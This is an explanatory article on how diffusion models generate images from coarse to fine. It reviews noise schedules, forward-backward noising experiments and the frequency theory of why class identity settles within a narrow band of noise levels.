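# How diffusion models generate from coarse to fine, and why class identity appears abruptly at particular noise levels

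## Noise levels, denoising, and two meanings of "coarse"

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Developers mix random noise into real examples, such as photographs, and train a neural network to estimate the originals from the noisy versions. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that it could produce high-quality images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use this method, and a variant works on text.

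*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as the refinement of coarse structures into fine details. Experiments and theory suggest that an image's class, such as leopard or sofa, settles within a narrow band of noise levels, while small details change smoothly throughout. To state this precisely, we need a measure of noise that works across models and a distinction between two meanings of "coarse".

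### Adding noise

To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Ho and colleagues scale these to lie between −1 and 1. If $x_0$ is the clean image, its noisy version is

$$x = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $a = 1$ the image is untouched, and at $a = 0$ only noise remains. The square roots keep the overall spread constant: if the pixel values have variance 1, the mixture has variance $a + (1-a) = 1$.

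Ho and colleagues go from a clean image to nearly pure noise in 1,000 steps. Step $t$ shrinks the image very slightly and adds fresh noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After $t$ steps, $a$ (usually written $\bar\alpha_t$) is the product of the factors $(1-\beta)$ so far. Sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, so a program can compute any step directly with the formula above. The rule that sets how fast $a$ falls is called the noise schedule. This forward process needs no training.

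### The denoiser and the score

In training, the program picks a random image, a random step and a random $z$, combines them into a noisy image, and gives the network that image and the step number. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Subtracting the estimated noise and undoing the shrinkage gives an estimate of the clean image, so the network is a denoiser.

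The squared error matters here. The guess that minimises expected squared error is always an average, so the ideal denoiser outputs the mean of all clean images compatible with the noisy input, each weighted by its probability given that input:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]$$

If images have a single pixel, and half have value +1 and half −1, the ideal denoiser is $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{a}\,x/(1-a)\big)$. With little noise ($a = 0.99$), a noisy reading of $x = 0.5$ gives an output of 1.00 to two decimals, because a −1 could hardly have produced that reading. At $a = 0.5$, the same reading gives 0.61, which corresponds to an 80% chance that the pixel was +1. At $a = 0.01$, it gives 0.05, which is close to a coin toss. No clean image has a value of 0.61 or 0.05. Similarly, the ideal output for a photograph at high noise is a blend of many different pictures, which looks like a blur.

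Generation relies on a closely related quantity, the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. It gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises its probability fastest. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the link between the two, Tweedie's identity, which in the notation used here reads

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \frac{\sqrt{a}\,D(x) - x}{1-a}$$

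The distribution of noisy images is a sum of Gaussians, one for each clean image, centred at that image shrunk by $\sqrt{a}$. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability at $x$ points toward the centre, and its length is the distance to the centre divided by $1-a$. For the whole sum, the gradient is the average of these individual gradients, each weighted by the probability that $x$ came from that Gaussian. The average of the centres with the same weights is $\sqrt{a}\,D(x)$, which gives the formula. A network that has learned to denoise has therefore also learned the score.

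### Generation as a walk back from noise

To generate an image, the sampler draws pure Gaussian noise and then, for $t$ from 1,000 down to 1, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\big(x_t + \beta_t\, s(x_t)\big) + \sigma_t z$$

where $s$ is the learned score, $z$ is fresh noise (left out at the last step) and $\sigma_t$ is a fixed constant. Each step moves the sample a little way along the score, undoes a little shrinkage and adds some new randomness. Ho and colleagues write the same update in terms of the predicted noise, which is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-a}$.

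As Lu explains, the reverse process has to match the whole distribution of noisy data at each noise level. It does not retrace any particular path of the forward process. If someone adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph of a leopard and runs the reverse process from there, the result is a different image, sampled from those compatible with the noisy one. Forward-backward experiments, which add noise to a real example up to a chosen level and let the model remove it, depend on this.

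The walk also has a deterministic version, which puts half as much weight on the score and adds no fresh noise. With an exact score, it produces the same distribution as the random version at every noise level. Its only randomness is in the starting noise, which therefore determines the final image, including its class. In the random version, the outcome remains undetermined for longer. A claim that a sample "commits" to a class at some noise level therefore needs a definition that specifies the process, and Lu warns against substituting one sampler for the other when the quantity of interest depends on paths.

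### Noise in text

Text has no pixel values to perturb, so masked diffusion hides words instead. In the version that Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, use, each word still visible at step $t$ of $T$ turns into a placeholder with probability $1/(T-t+1)$, and a hidden word stays hidden. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The chance that a word survives the first $t$ steps is

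$$\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{T-2}{T-1}\cdots\frac{T-t}{T-t+1} = \frac{T-t}{T}$$

so a fraction $t/T$ of the text is hidden on average, and all of it at the end. The network reads the words that remain and gives, for every gap, a probability for each word in the vocabulary. This too is a conditional average. If a word is a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, then averaging those lists over all compatible texts yields exactly the list of probabilities. Generation starts from a fully hidden text and fills it in.

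For text, the noise level is the fraction of words that are masked. It can't be converted into an image noise level, because Gaussian noise damages every pixel a little, whereas masking removes some words completely and leaves the others intact.

### Why step numbers mislead

For images, the standard measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio, which Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, define as the squared weight on the data divided by the variance of the noise. With the formula above it equals

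$$\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A high noise level means a low signal-to-noise ratio. On the original linear schedule, this ratio falls from about 10,000 after the first step to about 0.00004 after the last, so it is best plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Many papers give step numbers instead, but the noise level at a given step depends on the schedule. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) found in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that the linear schedule destroys small images too quickly. At 64 × 64 pixels, the last quarter of the process was almost pure noise, and skipping up to 20% of the reverse steps barely hurt the results. They proposed a cosine schedule, in which $a$ follows a squared cosine and declines steadily through the middle of the process. With 1,000 steps, the two formulas give the following.

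| Signal-to-noise ratio | $a$ | Step, linear schedule | Step, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 93 | 189 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 259 | 496 |
| 0.085 | 0.079 | 500 | 818 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 800 | 975 |

So "halfway through" means a ratio of about 0.085 on the linear schedule and about 1 on the cosine schedule, which is more than ten times as high. Going from a ratio of 1 down to 0.085 takes 241 steps on the linear schedule and 322 on the cosine one. The total number of steps varies too. Nichol and Dhariwal ran most of their experiments with 4,000, and step 500 of a 4,000-step cosine schedule has a ratio of about 23, which is a nearly clean image. A change that looks abrupt when plotted against one model's step number may therefore look more gradual when plotted against another's, which matters for any claim that class appears suddenly.

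The ratio is also the better axis for a mathematical reason. Kingma and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many steps, two models with different schedules generate the same distribution of images, provided that the schedules start and end at the same ratios and that the denoisers agree at every ratio up to a rescaling of the input. This also covers models that add noise without shrinking the image. An image plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has a ratio of $1/\sigma^2$, and dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ recovers the formula above. With a finite number of steps and imperfectly trained networks, the choice of schedule still affects quality, which is why Nichol and Dhariwal could improve results by changing it.

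Many other schedules are in use. The survey in *Improved Noise Schedule for Diffusion Training* (2024) includes models that draw the logarithm of the noise intensity at random, and flow-matching models, which mix data and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$. For flow-matching models, the signal-to-noise ratio is $((1-t)/t)^2$, which is 16 at $t = 0.2$ and 1 at $t = 0.5$. Comparing models by $t$ can mislead, because the same $t$ can correspond to different noise levels under different schedules. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, locate the loss of class at about $t = 0.5$ in the image model DiT-XL and very close to $t = 1$ in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They expect such a gap because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is more powerful. That may be right, but a difference in schedules would also shift the threshold,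 and only converting to signal-to-noise ratios could distinguish the two explanations.

The ratio is measured per pixel, so its effect depends on image size. Doubling an image's resolution turns each pixel into a block of four. Averaging the block cuts the noise variance to a quarter and leaves smooth regions unchanged, so at the same per-pixel ratio, large shapes are about four times clearer in the bigger image. Noise levels are strictly comparable only for the same kind of data at the same size.

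### Large in space, or high in meaning

"Coarse" has two meanings in this literature, and papers switch between them. The first concerns spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A blurred outline or a pale sky over dark ground has low spatial frequency, while whiskers, fur and spots have high. Coarse structure in this sense is whatever survives blurring. The second concerns level of meaning. "Leopard" is then the coarsest fact about a picture, followed by its head and paws, then ears and eyes, and eventually edges.

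The two meanings often go together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a golden retriever and a golden British Shorthair cat, which can have similar fur up close but differ in overall shape and anatomy, so you could still tell them apart in a blurred photograph. A leopard and a jaguar have much more similar outlines, and one of the best ways to tell them apart is by the small dots inside the jaguar's rosettes, which blurring would erase. A gradual darkening from left to right is coarse in space, since it spans the whole image, but it reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows.

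Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to a picture of a leopard and had a model restore it. With enough noise, the result was a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. The spots are fine in space, but they survived noise that erased the class. This looks paradoxical if "coarse" has only its spatial meaning, because heavy noise should then wipe out small features first. The example is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but Sclocchi and colleagues support it with measurements on thousands of images.

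Sclocchi and colleagues also openly disagree with Ho and colleagues, who wrote that when the noise is large "only large scale features are preserved". Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, because Ho and colleagues describe the same experiment in terms of large-scale features in their text and "high-level attributes" in a caption. Some probably also comes from the data. Ho and colleagues used only images of faces for that experiment, so there was no change of class to observe, whereas Sclocchi and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

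### Order in generation and order in training

"Coarse first" can also describe two different sequences. One is the order in which structure appears as a trained model generates a single sample and the noise level falls. Ho and colleagues examined the denoiser's estimate of the clean image at successive steps of the reverse process and found that large-scale features appeared first and details last. The final steps settle differences too small to see. Ho and colleagues calculated that such differences take up more than half of the information needed to store a small image exactly.

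The other sequence is the order in which a network learns structure during training. It is measured in training updates and has no built-in connection with the noise level. Ho and colleagues pick the noise step at random for every training example, so the network trains on both nearly clean and nearly destroyed images from the first update. Their training objective gives very low noise levels less weight than the standard mathematical bound would, which may influence what the network learns early, but nothing in the procedure makes it learn to handle high noise before low noise.

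A network could in principle learn texture long before it learned to draw a whole animal, and still generate the animal's outline first in every picture. Studies of generation test a trained model at different noise levels, while studies of learning compare versions of a model at different stages of training or after different amounts of data. A result about the order of generation therefore does not settle the order of learning, or vice versa.

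## Experiments that add noise to a real image and then remove it

Several groups have run forward-backward experiments on images since 2020, comparing the originals with their restored versions. Most of the evidence for the claim that class disappears abruptly comes from these experiments.

### The procedure

The experimenter takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ and computes the noisy version $x_t$ directly with the mixing formula. The model then runs the random reverse process from step $t$ down to 0 and produces a new image $\hat{x}_0$. If $t$ is 0, the two images are identical. If $t$ is the last step, nothing of the original remains, so the new image is an unrelated sample. The experimenter repeats this for many images and values of $t$.

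The model has to be class-unconditional, meaning it receives no class label. A model given the label "leopard" would produce a leopard even from pure noise.

An ideal model draws $\hat{x}_0$ from all the clean images compatible with $x_t$, weighted by their probability. Seen from $x_t$, the original is also a draw from that same distribution. The chance that the two share a class is therefore

$$P(\text{same class}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c p(c \mid x_t)^2\Big]$$

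where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability of class $c$ given the noisy image. If the noisy image leaves a 90% chance of a leopard and a 10% chance of a jaguar, the class survives with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If it leaves 1,000 classes equally likely, the probability is 0.001.

### Faces

Ho and colleagues based their remark that large noise preserves only large-scale features on a variant of this procedure. They generated a face from pure noise instead of starting from a photograph, saved the noisy image at steps 1,000, 750, 500 and 250, and completed the picture several times from each saved image. For an ideal model the two procedures are equivalent, because a noisy image reached during generation has the same statistical relation to the final clean image as a noised photograph has to its original.

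The completions from step 1,000 differed widely, but those from later points in generation shared gender, hair colour, eyewear, pose and facial expression. Ho and colleagues concluded that the state at step 750 already encodes these attributes, although a viewer can't see them. On their linear schedule, step 750 has a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.003.

Ho et al. (2020) added noise to pairs of real face photographs up to step 500, mixed the two noisy versions in varying proportions and denoised the mixtures. Pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background varied smoothly between the two faces, but eyewear did not. Denoising the unmixed versions gave high-quality reconstructions of the original photographs.

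In *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) added noise to images at several signal-to-noise ratios and then removed it. In their example pictures, images restored from ratios below 0.01 shared only coarse attributes with the originals, such as the overall colour scheme. Those restored from ratios between 0.01 and 1 shared recognisable content with the originals, and those restored from ratios above 1 looked identical to them.

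Choi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no diffusion model. They made two noisy copies of one face and a noisy copy of another, then compared them with a standard measure of perceptual distance, averaging over 200 triplets. With little noise, copies of the same face were much closer than copies of different faces. The gap closed as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 1 to 0.01. This supports their boundaries, although it measures how noisy pictures look, not what a denoiser could recover from them. The completions from step 750 suggest that a denoiser can recover much more than this measure detects.

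### ImageNet, seen through a classifier

Sclocchi and colleagues measured how this procedure changes images. They used a class-unconditional model with 1,000 steps, trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, and started with 10,000 images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes. They ran each original and its restored version through ConvNeXt Base, an image classifier whose top five predictions include the correct class 96.9% of the time.

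Such a classifier processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to larger and more abstract ones, and the final layer gives a score for each class (these scores are known as logits). Sclocchi and colleagues used the layers as a stand-in for a hierarchy of features. For each layer they collected the activations for the original in a list $u$ and those for the restored image in a list $v$. They standardised every activation by its mean and spread over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and computed the cosine similarity

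$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two patterns match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The early layers changed first, at low noise, and kept drifting smoothly as the noise increased. The class scores stayed close to those of the original image until around step 500, when the similarity dropped sharply. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar to the original and the class scores were among the least similar.

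The example pictures fit this pattern. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. A car became a sofa, with the shape of the headlights kept as armrests. The leopard that turned into a spotted butterfly at high noise also became a wolf with eyes, nose and ears like the leopard's.

Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the measurement with three classifiers from another family, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. They again found a sharp drop in the class scores near step 500 and a smooth decline in the early layers, so the result is probably not specific to ConvNeXt. But all four classifiers are convolutional networks trained on the same ImageNet labels, so these tests don't show how much the labels contribute.

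As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues drew points from two widely separated Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, trained a small six-layer network to tell the clusters apart, and ran forward-backward experiments with the exact score. The class scores again dropped, at about 60% of the process, but the curves for the hidden layers fell with them and no curves crossed. A drop in class scores can therefore occur in data with no hierarchy, so the crossing is more distinctive of hierarchical data. Tree-structured artificial data in the same paper produce both the drop and the crossing. However, the control's small fully connected network is very different from ConvNeXt, so some of the contrast could come from the classifier.

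Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, found the same reversal when they applied the procedure to the same image 100 times in a row, always at the same noise level, and tracked the ConvNeXt layers. At noise step 100, the early layers drifted quickly from the original and the deep ones much more slowly. At step 400 the gap narrowed, and at step 800 the deep layers lost their similarity to the original slightly faster than the early ones. These curves average only 20 images, and the differences at step 800 appear only among similarities below 0.1. The two papers share an author, Matthieu Wyart, so this is more a consistency check than an independent replication.

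*A hidden hierarchy in AI image generation*, EPFL's summary of the work by Sclocchi and colleagues at the university, places the refinement of fine details at "early stages". That is right if time counts up from the clean image, as it does in these experiments, but a model generating an image refines the fine details last.

### What survives large noise

Both groups agree that small noise changes only fine details, but they disagree about large noise. If only high-level features survived large noise, the classifier's early layers would change the most and its deep layers the least. Sclocchi and colleagues found the opposite beyond step 500.

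The classifier measurement is weaker evidence about the spatial scale of the features that survive. An early layer that responds to local colour will give similar activations for any two pictures with the same arrangement of light and dark patches, even if every edge differs. High similarity in early layers could therefore reflect a surviving blur of colour, which is a large-scale feature, and Choi and colleagues found that the overall colour scheme lasts longest. The butterfly's colours are consistent with either large-scale or fine features surviving, though its black spots suggest that fine structure did.

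Ho and colleagues still obtained good reconstructions of faces at step 500, where ImageNet images lose their class. Gender and pose survived even at step 750, where the signal-to-noise ratio is about 25 times lower. Both sets of images are 256 × 256 pixels, so the ratios are comparable. High-level attributes can evidently survive heavy noise when the data contain only faces and the denoiser has few alternatives. The noise level at which class identity disappears therefore depends on which classes are in the data.

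### Following a single image

In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Kristian Georgiev, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT also measured when a feature of the finished image becomes likely, but they started from a generated image instead of a real one. They wanted to trace generated images back to the training examples that influenced them. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and generated an image of a horse. They then went back to intermediate steps, resumed generation many times from each one, and counted how often a classifier labelled the result a horse.

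The share of horses rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500 and was close to 100% after that. Other generated images showed similarly rapid rises. Three classifiers agreed on these rises: a standard ResNet, a ResNet trained to resist small adversarial changes, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text and had no special training on CIFAR-10.

The most influential training examples changed at about the same time. Around step 575, the images that pushed generation towards the final picture began to include horses. After about step 500, the images that pushed away from it were horses too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then nothing could steer the picture away from being a horse, so these images opposed only features that were still undecided, such as the horse's colour.

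They also tested Stable Diffusion 2 with the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase", generating 60 completions at each step and using CLIP to choose between pairs of descriptions such as "white blouse" and "dark blouse". Different features appeared at different steps, but each usually appeared within a short interval. Features other than class can therefore appear abruptly too. A blouse's colour is hardly a high-level feature, so this result fits poorly with a simple division in which class switches suddenly and everything else changes gradually.

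### How abrupt is the change?

A curve can look sharp because of how it was measured as well as because of how the images change. If a classifier scores a restored animal as 51% leopard and 49% jaguar, its top label is leopard, and a tiny change can switch the label to jaguar. Sclocchi and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing all 1,000 class scores. Related classes probably have similar scores, so turning a leopard into a jaguar may change the scores only a little, while turning it into a butterfly changes them a lot. Georgiev and colleagues use labels, but they measure the share of horses among many completions, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and directly estimates $p(c \mid x_t)$.

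How the images are combined matters more. At each noise level, the curves of Sclocchi and colleagues show the most common similarity among 10,000 images, not the average. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe averaging over 100,000 samples.) Suppose every image either keeps its class, with a similarity of 0.9, or loses it, with a similarity of 0.1, and the share keeping it falls steadily from 90% to 10%. The average then falls gradually from 0.82 to 0.18. The most common value stays at 0.9 until the share falls below half and then drops to 0.1, so a gradual change across the population would look abrupt.

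*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contains the same comparison of ConvNeXt class scores, averaged over 10,000 images. The curve still drops sharply, but at about step 600 rather than step 500. So the choice of statistic doesn't create the drop, but it may help explain why the two locations differ.

Averaging over images can also hide abrupt changes. If each image lost its class at a precise noise level, but that level varied from image to image, the average would fall gradually. Only curves for individual images, like those of Georgiev and colleagues, can distinguish gradual changes within each image from sudden changes at different noise levels.

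The step numbers on the horizontal axis are hard to convert to noise levels because the sources disagree about which model was used, and the two candidates have different noise schedules. Sclocchi and colleagues credit their model to a later paper by Dhariwal and Nichol, who used the linear schedule according to Choi and colleagues. On that schedule, step 500 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.085 and step 600 to about 0.027. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* credits the model to the earlier paper in which Nichol and Dhariwal introduced the cosine schedule, on which step 500 would correspond to a ratio of about 1. The linear schedule is more likely, since Kang and colleagues also use a 256 × 256 ImageNet model from the code of the later paper. The following table assumes the linear schedule.

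| Experiment | Step (of 1,000) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet | 100 | 8.7 | Deep layers last longest |
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet | 400 | 0.24 | Gap between layers narrows |
| Sclocchi and colleagues, ImageNet | 500 | 0.085 | Most common similarity of class scores drops |
| *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, ImageNet | 600 | 0.027 | Average similarity of class scores drops |
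| Georgiev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 650 to 500 | 0.014 to 0.085 | "Horse" becomes near certain |
| Ho and colleagues, faces | 750 | 0.003 | Completions still share gender and pose |
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet | 800 | 0.0015 | Early layers last slightly longer |

The horse gives a rough test of whether the band's narrowness depends on the axis. Its class settles over 15% of the steps, during which the ratio changes sixfold, or about 9% of its full range on a logarithmic scale. The same band would occupy 107 of 1,000 steps on a cosine schedule and run from $t = 0.89$ to $t = 0.77$ on the flow-matching scale. The change takes up between 9% and 15% of the process on all of these axes. It is fast but not instantaneous, so "within a narrow band" describes it better than "at a threshold".

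The position of the horse's band can't be compared directly with the ImageNet results because CIFAR-10 images are eight times smaller in each direction. At the same signal-to-noise ratio per pixel, their large shapes are about 64 times less clear. After adjusting for this, the horse's class settles at much higher noise than an ImageNet class, probably in part because CIFAR-10 has only nine other classes.

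### Model or data?

With an ideal denoiser, the probability that the restored image has the same class as the original depends only on the data and the noise, so the experiment measures how much the noisy image still reveals about the class. A sharp drop in this probability would then mean that noise destroys the evidence for the class over a narrow range of levels. Kang and colleagues also prove that if the denoiser is exact, the original and restored images are statistically interchangeable, so restored images follow the same distribution as real ones.

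Real denoisers make errors, and a poor one could lose the class even where the noisy image still determines it. Repeating the procedure exposes these errors. An exact model could mask and refill a text forever and still return natural text. When Kang and colleagues tried this with LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, the text became degraded or nonsensical after about 300 words had been masked and refilled in total, so they limited their measurements to shorter runs. In those runs, the internal layers of a second language model, Mistral 7B, showed a reversal like the one in images, at about 80% masking in a single round.

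The noise level at which the drop occurs therefore depends on both the data and the model, which may partly explain why the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested had different thresholds. Training a classifier on the noisy images themselves would separate the two influences more directly. If the classifier could still name the class at a noise level where the restored images had lost it, the denoiser would be responsible for the loss. If it failed at the same level, the class information would probably be gone from the noisy image.

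## The frequency account: why large shapes return before fine detail

In the forward-backward experiments, low-level features changed gradually as the noise grew, while the class scores dropped over a narrow range of noise levels. The simplest theory of denoising explains the gradual change. It describes an image as a sum of waves and predicts how much of each wave an ideal denoiser can recover.

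### One multiplier for each frequency

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves without losing any information. A wave of frequency 1 goes from light to dark and back once across the image, and a wave of frequency 100 does so 100 times. The power $S$ of a frequency is the variance of that wave's strength across a collection of images. The noise in diffusion models is independent from pixel to pixel, so it is "white", with the same power at every frequency.

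Suppose that the images follow a Gaussian distribution whose statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, with an average of zero. The waves are then independent of each other, so the denoiser can treat each one separately. Take a wave of true strength $s$ and a noisy reading $y = s + n$, where the noise $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If the denoiser multiplies the reading by $m$, its expected squared error is

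$$(1-m)^2 S + m^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the signal that the multiplier removes and the second is the noise that it lets through. The sum is smallest at

$$m = \frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}$$

For Gaussian data, no more complicated rule does better than this one, which engineers call the Wiener filter. *Diffusion Probabilistic Model Made Slim* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) derives it for diffusion models with a linear denoiser.

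In photographs, power falls steeply with frequency, roughly as $1/f^2$. Setting $S = 1/f^2$ gives these multipliers at three noise levels:

| Frequency | Power | Noise st. dev. 1 | Noise st. dev. 0.1 | Noise st. dev. 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

At a noise standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$, the denoiser keeps the broadest wave almost intact, halves the wave at frequency 10 and nearly removes the one at frequency 100. In general, it halves the wave at frequency $f = 1/\sigma$, which is the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio. This frequency rises as the noise falls, so large shapes return first and fine detail last.

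In this theory, frequencies return in a smooth order, with no threshold at any noise level. The multiplier for any one frequency climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 while the signal-to-noise ratio rises 81-fold. In the experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, the horse's class settled while the ratio rose only about sixfold. Even centred on the multiplier's half-way point, a sixfold rise takes it only from 0.29 to 0.71. The theory also can't represent separate classes, because a Gaussian distribution has a single peak.

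### From spectra to an order of generation

Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) used this argument in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* to explain why diffusion models generate from coarse to fine. They showed that the power of the image and the power of the noise add up on average. As white noise grows, it therefore drowns out the highest frequencies first, and the reverse process has to restore them last.

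Rissanen and colleagues also built a model that makes the order explicit. Its forward process blurs the picture as if brightness were heat spreading through a metal plate, and each wave decays at a rate proportional to its squared frequency. Generation starts from a flat colour and sharpens the picture step by step. The model also needs a little noise (standard deviation 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1), because otherwise the blurring would in principle be exactly reversible and each blurred image would lead back to only one original. *Blurring Diffusion Models* (2022) adds the correction that the exact reverse of this process needs a different amount of randomness at each frequency, whereas Rissanen and colleagues add the same amount to all of them.

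Sander Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, measured the spectrum of a set of ImageNet photographs and found that power falls as $1/f^{2.454}$. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, found an exponent of 2.70 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With a steeper spectrum, the half-way frequency rises a little more slowly as the noise decreases. Cutting the noise's standard deviation tenfold raises that frequency tenfold if the exponent is 2, but only 6.5-fold with Dieleman's exponent.

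Dieleman compares diffusion to autoregression, the method most language models use to predict each word from the words before it. A diffusion model similarly predicts higher frequencies from the lower ones it has already produced. Dieleman stresses that the comparison is loose, because at any noise level neither signal nor noise dominates across a wide band of frequencies, and the order from low to high frequencies holds on average over many images but not necessarily for a single one.

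The coarse-to-fine order also fails for sound. The average spectrum of Dieleman's speech and music recordings peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz, so noise removes their frequencies from weakest to strongest, not from high to low. In general, the features with the most power return first, so large shapes return first only in data with spectra like those of photographs.

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, state the rule in this more general form. They replace waves with principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies most, and solve the deterministic reverse process exactly for Gaussian data. At signal-to-noise ratio $r$, the denoiser's estimate of a component with variance $\lambda$ has reached a fraction

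$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda r}{1+\lambda r}}$$

of its final value. This is the square root of the multiplier above. When noise and signal have equal variance, the fraction is 0.71, and components with larger variance get there earlier.

Wang and Vastola compared the solution with trained models. It predicts that each path from noise to image stays close to a plane, and the best-fitting plane accounted for 99.98% of the variation along a path in a face model and 99.54% in Stable Diffusion. The solution also described the early phase of generation accurately, using only the mean and covariance of the training data. They suggest that a sampler could skip this phase by computing its result directly.

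The theory also predicts the order in which meaningful features appear. In face images, gender, head orientation and skin colour account for more variance than glasses or hair texture, so they should appear earlier. But this works only where the meaningful features also have high variance. The small dots that distinguish a jaguar from a leopard, for example, contribute very little variance.

In the Gaussian solution, a disturbance along one component changes only that component of the final image. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports similar behaviour in large image models, where noise that the sampler adds in one frequency band becomes features in the same band. Its method uses this to choose which frequencies of noise to add at each step, and improves image quality without retraining the model.

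### Noise strong enough to erase the largest structures

A model can generate the large structures from scratch only if its training includes noise that destroys them. In the example above, cutting the multiplier at frequency 1 to 0.01 takes a noise standard deviation of 10, which is 100 times the level that halves the multiplier at frequency 10.

For example, in *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to refine global forecasts from a grid of about 100 km to one of about 30 km. The coarse forecast already contains the large weather systems, so the model generates only the difference between the coarse and fine versions. Low noise might seem sufficient for this, and the first million training steps used noise with a typical standard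 deviation of about 0.3.

However, each forecast has 421,120 grid points and 68 variables, many of them strongly correlated, and such data keep some recognisable structure even under very heavy noise. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues argue that a model can't learn how these structures emerge from pure noise if its training never fully erases them. When generation starts from pure noise, the model may treat a random fluctuation as a real pattern and refine it. To improve the generation of extremes such as tropical cyclones, they trained for another 100,000 steps with noise standard deviations of up to 10,000, and they start generation at that level.

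Image models can have a mild version of the same problem. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the last step has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.00004 per pixel. Averaging the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image raises the ratio for overall brightness 65,536-fold. If average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, its ratio at the last step is still about 0.24, so the noisiest training images contain a faint trace of it, while the pure noise that sampling starts from contains none. Lin and colleagues identified this mismatch, and Mao and Li connect it to the difference between the flat spectrum of noise and the steep spectrum of images.

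### Is the order necessary?

The coarse-to-fine order comes from adding white noise to data with a steep spectrum, so changing the noise changes the order. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called EqualSNR, in which the noise has the same spectrum as the data. Every frequency then has the same signal-to-noise ratio at every step, so the model has to generate all of them together.

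They compared it with the standard process using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, as seen by an image classifier. Lower is better. For a fair comparison, they matched the signal-to-noise ratio averaged over frequencies at each step. They did this twice, once adjusting EqualSNR to fit the standard process and once the reverse. With 1,000 steps, the scores were:

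| Images | Standard | EqualSNR, adjusted to match | Standard, adjusted to match | EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| LSUN churches, 128 × 128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that EqualSNR performs on a par with the standard process. That is about right for CIFAR-10 and the churches, where the two processes' best scores are within 0.3 of each other. On faces the standard process is clearly ahead, at 6.59 against 8.56. These scores are comparable only with each other, because the same standard CIFAR-10 model scores 17.70 here and 4.81 with another implementation of the FID.

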